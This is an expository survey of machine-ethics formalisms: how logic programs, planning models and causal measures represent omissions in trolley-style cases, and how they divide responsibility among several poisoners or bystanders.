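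The result depends entirely on this default. If the default utility for each patient is survival, leaving Billy alone does a harm of 1 to each of the five, because killing him would have saved them. The total is 5 against 1, so minimising harm means killing Billy. Beckers and colleagues could hardly call survival an unreasonable default for a sick person, since they used being cured as the default for the patients with the disease. They justified that choice by pointing out that effective treatments exist, but the calculation was supposed to settle whether Billy's organs count as an available treatment.

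Beckers and colleagues do not think plain addition is always right, and they propose two changes. One is to weight probabilities as people do. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that most people think it worse for five million residents of a city to run a one-in-a-million risk of death from poison gas than for one person to die prematurely. The same people see nothing terrible in five million drives to the pharmacy for headache pills, even if each drive carries the same risk of death. Beckers and colleagues explain that people treat the familiar risk of driving as nearly zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar one. A machine with such weights would match human reactions better, but they note that a policy-maker also has to ask whether people ought to react this way. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died.

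The other change concerns who suffers the harm. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if chance picks them out. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller list groups that a policy must not single out, and add a penalty α to the total if the average harm in any of them exceeds the average for everyone by more than β. A group may consist of one person, so this gives Billy a second protection. Suppose survival is again the default and β is 0.5. If the hospital kills Billy, his harm is 1 and the average over all six people is 1/6, so the penalty applies and the total is 1 + α. If it spares him, each patient's harm is 1 and the average is 5/6, so no penalty applies and the total is 5. Killing Billy therefore has the higher total if α is greater than 4, or greater than 9 if his organs could save ten people.

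## How do programs that reason about ethics represent doing nothing?

Researchers in machine ethics have often programmed the trolley case, in which a bystander can throw a switch so that a runaway train kills one person on a side track instead of five workers. They usually add the footbridge case, in which only pushing a man in front of the train will save the five. Throwing the switch is easy to program because it is an event with an effect, but it is less obvious how to represent leaving the switch alone. A programmer can list it as one more action, treat it as the absence of any action, or leave it out, and the choice can change the program's verdict.

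### The switch in the event calculus

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wanted a program that could infer what an action causes. In an earlier program, by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, the rules for the footbridge case label the killing intentional, and those for the switch case label it unintentional. The program can then apply a ban on intentional killing, but the programmers have already judged which killing is intentional.

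Berreby and colleagues instead describe the scene in the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It contains events and fluents, which are properties that can change over time, such as the position of the train. A fluent normally stays as it is until an event starts or ends it. Some events are actions, which an agent has to choose, while others happen automatically as soon as their preconditions hold.

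The program itself is in answer set programming. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that follow from them without contradiction. A rule may contain "not", meaning that the program cannot derive something, so a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. For the trolley, the programmer writes by hand

- where everyone is at the start, with five people on section 4 of the main track, one on section 3 of the side track, one on a bridge, and the train on section 0 of the main track,
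- the two actions, push and switch, and the two automatic events, run and crash, with their preconditions and effects,
- which events take priority over others, so that a train that crashes stops running,
- which fluents count as rights, so that an event that ends somebody's life is undesirable, and
- how many people are in each group.

The solver derives that, after the switch, the train runs along the side track one section at a time and hits the one person at time 4. It also derives that the switch prevents the crash with the five. One event prevents another if it ends something the other needed, everything else the other needed is in place, and the other never happens. Oddly, in the printed output the train also runs along the main track in the first step, so it is briefly on both tracks. The five survive because a priority rule drops the train's next move towards them.

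Another set of rules encodes the doctrine of double effect. Throwing the switch passes, because the death on the side track plays no part in saving the five. Pushing the man from the bridge fails, because the crash with him prevents the crash with the five. The rules also compare the number of people harmed with the number saved. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, criticise this comparison for considering only numbers. For the original case, the solver returns one answer, in which the agent throws the switch.

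The program has no option for leaving the switch alone, however. One of its rules requires the agent to perform exactly one of two actions, switching or pushing, so the output shows that switching passes a test that pushing fails, but not whether the bystander may stand still. Berreby and colleagues note that if the numbers of people on the two tracks are swapped, switching becomes impermissible. Pushing remains impermissible, so the program would then have no answer, although a human bystander could walk away.

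An easy repair is to change "exactly one" to "at most one" in the rule, which would let the agent do nothing. But the permissibility rules only prohibit actions that occur, so doing nothing would be permissible by default, although nobody had written a rule that said so. In the original case, the program would return two answers, throwing the switch or doing nothing and letting five people die, with no reason to prefer either.

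### Omissions as events

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia added omissions to their model in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018). They say that an omission occurs when an agent could have performed an action and did not. Each omission belongs to a particular action, so a bystander who stands still omits to throw the switch and also omits everything else she could have done at that moment. An omission leaves the world as it was, but the program gives it causal effects opposite to those of the action. For example, omitting to turn off a light causes the light to stay on.

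The model then sorts causal relations by how the chain ends.

| | The outcome is an automatic event | The outcome is somebody's action or omission |
|---|---|---|
| It comes about | causes | enables |
| It does not come about | prevents | excludes |

If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John only enables Pat's action, because Pat still had to choose it. This distinction applies in the same way whether the chain of events starts with an action or an omission, so an omission can cause a death in the same sense as an action can.

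Berreby and colleagues do not apply this model to the trolley problem, but their rules can be applied to it. Throwing the switch would take the train off the main track, so omitting to throw it keeps the train there, and it hits the five people. The omission therefore causes five deaths and prevents the one on the side track, while the action causes that one death and prevents the five. A program with these rules can identify which option is the omission, but it represents both options with the same kinds of causal relation, causing and preventing.

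This goes further than the structural equations could, since renaming a variable in them was enough to make the bodyguard's omission look like an act. Here an action must change some fluent, and leaving a switch alone changes none, so it cannot be listed as an action under any name. The language itself supplies the default that the equations lacked, which is that things stay as they are or follow their automatic course unless an agent intervenes.

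The programmer can still change whether something counts as an action or an omission by choosing different fluents. Suppose a driver keeps a train braked by holding down a lever. In the 2015 version of the event calculus, the programmer can treat "held down" as a state that lasts until an event ends it, which makes letting go an action, or as a state that lapses unless the driver renews it at every step, which makes letting go a failure to press. The driver's hand does the same thing in both programs. The label doesn't depend on duties either. A parent and a stranger who don't feed a baby both omit the same action, provided that both could have performed it. Berreby and colleagues say that they take no side on whether the difference between actions and omissions matters morally.

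Once the program has found a causal relation, it runs alternative versions of the story to answer four questions about it:

- Would the outcome have been different if only this choice had been reversed?
- Was this choice the only way to bring the outcome about?
- Would the outcome have been unavoidable without this choice?
- Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable?

In their worked example, Paul finds a driver in a wrecked car. He gives first aid, moves the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. The driver would have died without the first aid. If Paul had omitted only the call, the driver would have recovered partly, and Paul could then have achieved a full recovery with exercises to rebuild the driver's muscles. The full recovery depended on the call under the first test, but under the second, the call was not the only way to achieve it.

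The first test gives this result only because the program treats omissions as the default, as Berreby and colleagues state. When reversing a choice opens up new options, such as the exercises, the program assumes that nobody takes them. If it instead assumed that Paul would go on helping as he had so far, the driver would have recovered fully without the call, and the call would fail the first test. The program outputs relations and properties like these but does not determine which choices are permissible.

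### Deaths as a direct effect

Other systems do not model the train. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) criticise two ways of doing this. One is to make one death a built-in effect of pulling the lever and five deaths a built-in effect of "doing nothing". They give the model by Bonnemains and colleagues as an example. The other is to compare the world before and after the choice and attribute every change to the agent.

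If people have a right to live, the first shortcut makes pulling the lever and standing still both bad in themselves, much like shooting somebody. A principle that forbids intrinsically bad acts then rules out both options, but only because of how the programmer wrote the effects. The second shortcut gives wrong results when other agents are present. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the train turns off, the program also attributes that death to the bystander.

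Sarmiento and colleagues would describe both options by their effects on the trolley's movement and let the program derive the deaths. They would keep doing nothing as one of the two actions, and object only to the effects that programmers give it. Their system, ACE (for action, causality and ethics), continues the work of Berreby and colleagues. It uses a definition of causation that the legal scholar Richard Wright named the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their logic program finds exactly the causes that their definition allows.

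This definition handles cases where the but-for test fails. In one of their examples, waste from a loudspeaker factory pollutes a lake just enough to shut down a village's water supply. A few hours later, waste from a medicine factory doubles the pollution. Either discharge alone would have shut down the supply, so the village would have lost its water even without the first one. Under this definition, the first discharge is still the cause. If both factories discharge at the same time, both discharges are causes.

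### Refraining as a separate action

HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent, is a software library for checking an action against an ethical principle. It uses structural equations like those for the poisoner and the bodyguard. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, give this model of the switch:

survive1 := pull, …, survive5 := pull, survive6 := ¬pull.

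Sarmiento and colleagues count this among the few works that have a mechanism for finding causes. But these equations leave out the train and connect the lever directly to who lives.

The program applies Immanuel Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. An action treats somebody as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means". On the first, an action treats somebody as a means if something that affects her helps bring about one of its goals. The sixth person's death does not help save the other five, so pulling the lever is permissible. On the second, an action treats somebody as a means if any of its direct consequences affects her. Pulling the lever then treats the sixth person as a means, and since no goal benefits her, it is impermissible.

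HERA requires exactly one action to be true in every situation, and "pull" is the only action in this model. The program therefore cannot evaluate leaving the lever alone unless the programmer adds an action for it. Lindner and Bentzen do add one in another case, in which Alice is drowning and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. The equation is

drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue,

so she drowns if there was an accident and Bob does not rescue her. The program finds both actions permissible on both readings. Lindner and Bentzen explain that Bob is not using Alice when he goes about his business.

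For the second reading, however, this result depends on how they wrote the equation. "Refrain" does not appear in it. If we set "refrain" to false and change nothing else, "rescue" is still false and Alice still drowns, so refraining is not a but-for cause of her death. Suppose the programmer had written

drown := accident ∧ refrain.

Bob always does exactly one of the two things, so this equation gives the same outcome in every situation the model allows. But it makes refraining a but-for cause of the drowning. On the second reading, Bob then treats Alice as a means and none of his goals benefits her, so refraining is impermissible. The two programs therefore give different verdicts on the same case.

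To get a duty to rescue, Lindner and Bentzen add a second principle by hand, under which the agent should choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This favours the rescue, because refraining has no goals in the model. They also describe a man who wastes his artistic talent, a case they cannot handle because being lazy benefits him just as becoming an artist would.

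A user of the library writes a model in a short text file, selects an action and a principle, and gets "True" or "False". In the sample run, a man kills himself to escape pain, and the output is "False". The other cases are just as small and include an amputation, a gift of flowers and a false promise. The researchers were also studying whether people find such reasoning appropriate in social robots.

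### The empty plan

Robots usually carry out long sequences of actions, and judging each step separately can be misleading. A utilitarian check on single steps would forbid an action that temporarily lowers utility, even if a much better result later depends on it. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore judges whole plans. Its model of the switch case has four variables, for the man on one track, the five men on the other, the tram and the lever. Pulling the lever changes its position. The tram moves forward at set times whatever the agent does. The programmer assigns each fact a utility, here 5 if the five are alive and −5 if they are dead, and 1 if the man is alive and −1 if he is dead.

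This language always includes doing nothing as the empty action, written ε, which has no preconditions or effects. The empty plan contains only empty actions. Two of the principles that Lindner and colleagues define differ only in which other plans they consider. Let s(π) be the final state that a plan π leads to, and call a fact f a harm of π if s(π) ⊨ f and u(f) < 0.

- Do no harm: π is permissible if and only if, for every harm f of π, s(π′) ⊨ f for every plan π′ that results from replacing some of the actions in π with ε.
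- Asimovian: π is permissible if and only if, for every harm f of π, s(π′) ⊨ f for every alternative plan π′.

Under the first principle, a plan is acceptable if skipping parts of it would not avoid any of its harms. Under the second, a plan is acceptable if nothing the agent could have done would avoid any of its harms. Every plan that satisfies the second principle also satisfies the first, because skipping parts of the plan is one of the things the agent could have done.

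The two principles judge the empty plan differently. The do-no-harm principle always permits it, however many people die, because it has no actions to skip. This is the default-action account of harm with inaction as everyone's default, so it would permit a doctor to withhold a treatment as readily as it would permit a stranger to do nothing. The Asimovian principle, which is modelled on Asimov's First Law, forbids the empty plan because pulling the lever would save the five. It also forbids pulling the lever because the empty plan would save the man, so it permits neither plan.

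Even this result depends on what counts as a plan. The paper's formal definition requires a plan to reach the agent's goal, which here is that the five survive, so the empty plan does not qualify. If only plans in this sense counted as alternatives, no alternative to pulling the lever would spare the man, and the Asimovian principle would permit pulling it. Lindner and colleagues clearly intend any sequence of actions to count, and they treat doing nothing as an option throughout.

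Both principles use a but-for comparison, so both have trouble with cases where a backup would cause the same harm. Suppose we model Baxter, the second assassin, as an event that kills Victor if Sassan has not already done so. Victor is then dead at the end of every plan. Both principles permit Sassan to shoot, because he could not have kept Victor alive by skipping a step or choosing another plan.

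The same paper formalises double effect with five conditions. No action in the plan may be bad in itself, the goal must include something good, the goal must include nothing bad, no harm may be a means to the goal, and the total utility at the end must be above 0. The program tests whether a harm is a means by deleting it from the effects of some of the actions and checking whether the goal still comes about. The five people are still safe if the man on the side track survives, but the tram kills them if the man from the footbridge never lands on the track, so only the harm to the second man is a means to saving them.

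| Principle | Pull the lever | Leave the lever | Push the man | Leave the man | Checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intrinsically bad actions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Greatest utility | Yes | No | Yes | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | No | Yes | No | Yes | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | No | No | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| No harm as a means | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | co-NP-complete |
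| Double effect | Yes | No | No | No | co-NP-complete |

Lindner and colleagues do not discuss what double effect implies for doing nothing, but the two verdicts in the last row follow from their numbers. If the agent does nothing in either case, one man lives and five die, so the total is 1 − 5 = −4 and the last condition fails. At the footbridge, the principle therefore forbids both options, although people who object to pushing generally think one should leave the man alone.

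The last column shows how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a plan. For the first principle, the program only has to read through the actions. For do-no-harm, it may have to try every way of skipping parts of the plan, and a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion of these. A violation is quick to demonstrate once found, but no known method always finds one without this kind of search, which is roughly what "co-NP-complete" means. The Asimovian principle is probably harder still, because the program has to consider every plan the agent could have made, and so has to solve the planning problem itself. (PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem.) This difficulty is separate from the moral objections to holding a machine responsible for everything it could have prevented.

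These theorems are about worst cases, and a household robot's plans may be much easier to check. Lindner and colleagues worked out the verdicts for the two trolley cases from their definitions and did not report running a program on either case.

### Double effect in a theorem prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, did run a program, and theirs represents what the agent knows, believes and intends. They extend the event calculus with operators for these states and for obligations. An action complies with the doctrine if

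- F1: it is not forbidden,
- F2: its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a threshold γ,
- F3: the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one, and
- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one.

Their test for whether a harm is a means to a good effect removes the people and things involved in the harm from the description of the world. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm counts as a means. They admit the test is imperfect. When somebody breaks a window with a bat, for instance, removing what was involved in the blow also removes the window.

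Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran two scenarios, the switch and the push, from a published set of 19 trolley problems, with two people in danger instead of five. The programmer writes by hand that each death has a utility of −1, that γ is 0.5, and that the agent ought to save both people. The program derives the agent's intention to save them from this obligation and the agent's belief in it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would rather derive the obligation too, but they point out that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the people. The switch takes 39 formulas to describe and the push takes 38. The switch meets all four conditions and the push fails only F4. Each check takes about a second or less.

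Doing nothing appears here only as a point of comparison. The program simulates each scenario with and without the action, taking about 0.6 seconds to simulate inaction, and computes the net benefit from the results. It does not test whether inaction complies with the doctrine. Inaction could hardly pass, because an action that starts and ends no fluents has a net utility of 0 under F2, which is below any positive threshold. This is not necessarily a flaw in the doctrine, which exists to justify actions that do some harm, and doing nothing may need no such justification. But a programmer who used the doctrine to filter a complete list of options could end up with an empty list, as in the planning model.

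### An omission as a negation

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic called FULL, in which an omission is just the negation of an action. If Does(a, b) means that agent a performs action b, then ¬Does(a, b) means that a omits b. Either can be a cause. The programmer can write

Causes(¬Does(a, b), φ),

which says that a's omitting b causes φ to be true. Olson acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether omissions are causes, but argues that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally, and that making sense of this requires treating the omission as a cause. The logic has no test that would discover such a cause, however. The programmer has to write the causal law, and could write one for the gardener who fails to water the flower and none for the Queen.

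FULL evaluates actions together with their purposes. It formalises another of Kant's rules, that one should act only on a principle one could will everybody to follow. The program models an agent who wills a world where everybody with the same purpose acts the same way, and who also wills to act on her principle in that world. If willing both leads to a contradiction, the principle is impermissible.

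Olson applies this to a woman, Karli, who never helps anyone so that she has time for leisure. The programmer supplies by hand the facts that everybody wants leisure and that nobody can live without someone else's help. The logic also has a rule that one must be alive to will anything. If everyone who wants leisure refuses to help, nobody helps Karli, so she is not alive. This is a contradiction, because she must be alive to will her principle. Never helping is therefore impermissible, and Karli must help somebody at some time.

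Two other proofs, about a false promise and the murder of a rival for a job, involve a different kind of contradiction: the behaviour would no longer achieve its purpose if everybody did the same. Following Kant, Olson takes this to yield a strict duty never to do the thing, while Karli's case yields only a duty to help sometimes and to some extent. The logic thus treats killing more strictly than failing to help, without assigning a default value to either. This would suit a defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing, but it gives little guidance on particular omissions. A jogger who runs past one drowning man but helps other people on other days has not broken the duty to help.

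The logic also seems to make it obligatory to throw the switch in the trolley case to save the five, and to push the man off the footbridge for the same purpose. Olson does not discuss this unwelcome consequence. It follows from the definition of obligation, under which an action is obligatory for some purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Suppose it is a background fact that leaving the switch alone does not save the five. Nobody can then consistently leave it alone in order to save them, so leaving it alone for that purpose is impermissible, and throwing it for that purpose is obligatory. Karli's case has a milder form of the problem, since the duty that Olson derives for her is, read literally, to help somebody in order to have time for leisure.

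Olson gives these three proofs on paper and notes a further limitation, which is that somebody has to describe an action before the logic can classify it. If the programmer describes a murder as "destroying a collection of cells", the logic may permit it, and choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

### Applying the tests outside the textbook

All of these verdicts concern thought experiments or invented stories. Sarmiento and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the field's existing solutions were still far from being able to handle real situations. They imagine a program that has to decide whether a vaccine should be compulsory. The question changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. The program would still give an answer if its programmer left out these facts. Their own model also assumes that the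 outcome of every action is certain, and the double-effect program of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cannot handle uncertainty either.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hoped that others would use their conditions to check existing systems as well as to build new ones. They sketched how this might work for a planner and for a system that maximises expected reward, but did not carry out the checks. The main obstacle is that whoever checks a system has to know what it intends. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both cars have the same options and utilities, and both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, and a record of what the cars did would not reveal the difference.

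A planner's intentions are easy to check because its programmer gives it an explicit goal. A system that only takes in sensor readings and returns actions has no such goal for the checker to examine. It could be made to state its intentions in words, but, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out, the check would then rely on the system reporting them honestly.

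## How is responsibility divided when several agents act or fail to act?

Three people, acting independently, each put a lethal dose of poison into a man's drink, and he dies. Three other people stand on a riverbank while a man drowns, though any of them could have pulled him out alone. Most people would probably think worse of the poisoners than of the bystanders. A program that checks one agent's options, as in the trolley cases, does not divide responsibility within either group. Researchers have proposed several measures that do, and some assign more responsibility to the bystanders than to the poisoners.

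### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's choice. If the choice was not a cause of the outcome at all, the degree is 0. Suppose that a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but if five voters had switched, each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive and the degree is 1. (The measure builds on an early version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause, which lets the modeller change other variables as well as freeze them.)

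For the poisoners, let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be 1 if the first, second and third person poisons the drink. The equation for the death is

D = P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ P₃.

The first poisoner's choice becomes decisive only if the other two leave the drink alone, so k is 2 and each poisoner's degree of responsibility is 1/3. For the bystanders, let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be 1 if each of them attempts the rescue. The man drowns if nobody does:

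D = ¬R₁ ∧ ¬R₂ ∧ ¬R₃.

Changing any one of these variables saves him, so k is 0 and each bystander's degree is 1. By this measure, each bystander is three times as responsible as each poisoner. With a hundred people in each group, each poisoner's degree would fall to 1/100, while each bystander's would still be 1.

This happens because the measure depends on how many backups the harm had, not on whether anybody acted. If each poisoner had put in a third of a lethal dose, the man would have died only because all three did so, and each would have a degree of 1. If the rescue had needed all three bystanders and none had moved, each bystander would have a degree of 1/3. Chockler and Halpern get the same contrast with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Each child has a degree of 1/2 if one rock is enough to break it and 1 if it takes two.

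Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They also point out that American tort law generally does not reduce a wrongdoer's responsibility just because someone else was a cause of the same injury. If both children break a $100 bottle and only one can pay, the owner can recover the full amount from her. A court that reasoned this way about the poisoners would not give each a third of the responsibility for a death.

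The measure has some experimental support. According to the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado found that it predicted people's judgments of responsibility in a group game better than a simple counterfactual test did. But the players in that game all had the same kind of task, counting triangles, so the result is weak evidence about how people compare killers with bystanders.

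### Trying to correct the ranking

One possible repair is to give some variables more weight than others. Chockler and Halpern suggest replacing the formula with

wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)),

where X is the agent's choice and W is the lightest set of other variables that must change to make it decisive. They want this to cover a porch that collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say that the unweighted degree is 1/2 for each person and that the heavier load should count for more. But the porch can bear 999 pounds, so it would have held without either load. Both choices are already decisive, W is empty, and the weighted formula gives 1 to each person whatever the weights are. The same is true of the bystanders, so no choice of weights can lower their score.

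The modeller can also restrict which alternatives count. Halpern and Pearl's early definition lets the modeller list certain settings as unreasonable and ignore them. If a stranger's rescue is on that list, his failure to rescue is no longer a cause and his degree of responsibility falls to 0, below the poisoners'. This works like ranking worlds by normality and has the same drawback, that the modeller has to know beforehand who was supposed to help. If the three bystanders are lifeguards, the modeller would presumably allow the rescue, and each lifeguard who stands by is again three times as responsible as a poisoner.

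Taking beliefs into account can also change how agents rank. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as his expected degree of responsibility, given the situations he considered possible before acting. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

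Suppose that each poisoner thinks there is an even chance, independently, that each of the other two will poison the drink. With probability 1/4 neither does, and his degree of responsibility is 1. With probability 1/2 one of them does, and it is 1/2. With probability 1/4 both do, and it is 1/3. His degree of blame is therefore

1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12.

A bystander who thinks each of the other two has a 50% chance of attempting the rescue expects the man to drown with probability 1/4, so his degree of blame is 1/4. The poisoner is now more to blame. But if the bystander thinks each of the others has only a 10% chance of helping, his blame rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and he is again more to blame than the poisoner. A poisoner who is certain that the other two will act has a degree of blame of 1/3, although his certainty hardly excuses him.

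### Responsibility gaps

Researchers who study responsibility in games often start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's principle of alternative possibilities, which says that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) interpret this strictly and call an agent counterfactually responsible for a harm if the harm occurred and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

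Each bystander had such a strategy, pulling the man out, so all three are responsible. None of the poisoners had one, because leaving the drink alone would not have stopped the other two, so nobody is responsible for the man's death. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. They give a second example in which two factories beside a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish.

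The definition also takes no account of who broke a rule. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov recall how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry ran into the back of his car. In their model, the lorry driver could not have avoided the collision by braking, while the uncle could have avoided it by driving on. The uncle is therefore the only person responsible, even though he was trying to obey the law.

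A responsibility gap can shrink if agents choose in a fixed order and each knows the earlier choices. Traffic rules about who gives way impose such an order at junctions. Suppose the poisoners are Ann, Ben and Cal, who choose in that order. If only Cal poisons the drink, he is responsible, because he could have kept the man alive. If Ann leaves the drink alone and Ben poisons it, there is still a gap. Ben could not have guaranteed the man's survival, since Cal might have poisoned the drink anyway, and by Cal's turn the man was certain to die.

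Jiang and Naumov close such gaps by asking who is responsible for the gap. If Ben had left the drink alone, either the man would have lived or Cal would have been responsible for his death. Ben could therefore have guaranteed that there was no gap, which makes him second-order responsible. If Ann has already poisoned the drink, Ben can no longer guarantee this, and there is a second-order gap. Ann could have avoided the second-order gap by leaving the drink alone, so she is third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in order, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n.

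When all three poison the drink, this method assigns all the responsibility to Ann. Ben and Cal are not responsible at any order, although they also gave lethal doses. The method serves its purpose of identifying somebody to hold to account, but it is a poor guide to how wrongly each person behaved. It also cannot be used to assign responsibility when nobody knows who went first.

The bystanders have the opposite problem, and making them choose in turn does not solve it. When several agents are responsible for the same harm, each can blame the others, which Jiang and Naumov call diffusion of responsibility. They point out that if two agents could each have prevented the harm when everyone chose at once, both could still have prevented it when choosing in turn. A designer who wants exactly one responsible agent therefore has to change what the agents can do, for instance by giving only one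 of them the means to rescue.

Checking a system for diffusion or gaps is hard when a compact logical formula describes the system. Deciding whether diffusion can occur means answering a question of the form "for every choice of these variables, is there a choice of those such that…?", and deciding whether a gap can occur adds another layer to the question. Jiang and Naumov prove that freedom from diffusion is Π₂-complete and freedom from gaps is Π₃-complete, where the subscript counts the layers. Surprisingly, checking that a system has neither problem is only Π₂-complete, so it is easier than checking for gaps alone. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes every gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each further order adds two layers. These are worst-case results, and a system with three agents is easy to check by hand.

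### The cost of helping

All of these measures ignore what it would have cost the agent to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include the cost. They first measure how much more likely the agent's choice a made the outcome φ than an alternative a′ would have done:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′)).

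Here Pr(φ | a) is the probability of φ if the agent is made to do a. The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is then

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0))/N,

where c is the cost of an action and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the largest value over all the alternatives. The probabilities need not be the ones the agent had in mind. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he will not hit anybody, but we can use the probability that he ought to have assigned.

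In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. He does nothing and Tom dies. Bob's choice changed the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, so δ is 1. Suppose that doing nothing costs 0, Bob's death costs 9.9, and N, which sets how much cost reduces blame, is 10. Bob's blameworthiness is then 1 × (10 − 9.9)/10 = 0.01. If he could have saved Tom by getting his clothes wet, at a cost of 0.1, it would be 0.99. But if N were 1,000, it would be about 0.99 even when the rescue would have killed him. They admit that how much the cost should matter is somewhat subjective, and the modeller decides this by choosing N.

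Without distinguishing acts from omissions, the formula could explain why people usually blame killers more than bystanders. Not poisoning a drink is usually safe and easy, while a rescue may be dangerous. This explanation is close to Bennett's view that killing seems worse than letting die because killing tends to be easier to avoid. But a defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing would object that the formula gives killers and bystanders the same discount. If a gang will kill a man unless he poisons a stranger, and the modeller counts his death as a cost of refusing, his blameworthiness for the poisoning is also 0.01. Many people would excuse Bob but not the poisoner.

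The three poisoners are a problem here too. If each is certain that the others will act, the man's chance of dying is 1 whatever any one of them does, so δ is 0 and nobody is to blame. If each bystander is certain that the others will do nothing, δ is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case in which every fisherman overfishes because he expects everyone else to, and they find it disconcerting that the individual blame may add up to so little. They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, which has a blameworthiness near 1 because it could have saved the fish. They think Chockler and Halpern's measure may help to divide this blameworthiness among the members. For the poisoners, that would again give 1/3 each.

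Blame in this account requires no default action, because the formula compares the agent's choice with every alternative. But if Bob could have shot Tom and does nothing, it would be strange to praise him for Tom's survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure praise against a default, which they say is typically doing nothing.

### Seeing to it and refraining

Most of the measures so far depend on whether the agent could have changed the outcome. Many logics of agency, called STIT logics after the phrase "seeing to it that", start instead from whether the agent's choice guaranteed it. In a common version, agent i sees to it that φ, written [i]φ, if i's choice makes φ certain whatever the others do and φ was not already inevitable.

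Jiang and Naumov illustrate the difference with a prisoner on death row who will escape execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support him. Both refuse, and he later turns out to have been innocent. Neither could have saved him alone, so neither is counterfactually responsible, but each guaranteed his execution by refusing. Each poisoner likewise saw to it that the man died. No bystander saw to it that he died, because one of the others could still have rescued him.

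To express refraining, the logic applies the same operator twice:

[i]¬[i]φ.

An agent i refrains from seeing to φ when i sees to it that i does not see to φ. In the version just described, this is true exactly when i does not see to φ but could have, which makes it a formal counterpart of an omission. Each bystander refrained from seeing to it that the man lived. None of the poisoners refrained, because none of them could have guaranteed that he lived.

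Emiliano Lorini and colleagues use a logic of this kind to distinguish active responsibility for an outcome the agent sees to from passive responsibility for an outcome the agent could have prevented. The poisoners are actively responsible and the bystanders passively responsible, so a designer could get the usual ranking by counting active responsibility as more serious.

However, the two labels do not reliably separate doing harm from allowing it. If nobody else is near the pond, the jogger guarantees the drowning by running on, as the other man does by pushing. Both are actively responsible, and both could have prevented the death. Timing can even reverse the expected verdict. Suppose that Alice poisons the drink before the bodyguard decides whether to give the antidote. Her choice does not guarantee the death, because he may still prevent it. If he then withholds the antidote, his choice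 does guarantee it. Only the bodyguard saw to the death, judged by what each choice guaranteed.

### Dividing a fixed total

Christel Baier, Florian Funke and Rupak Majumdar (2021) model the agents as players in a game that unfolds in steps, where a player may not know everything that has happened so far. They distinguish a group's responsibility across all the ways the game could go from its responsibility for what happened in one play, and use cooperative game theory to divide responsibility among its members.

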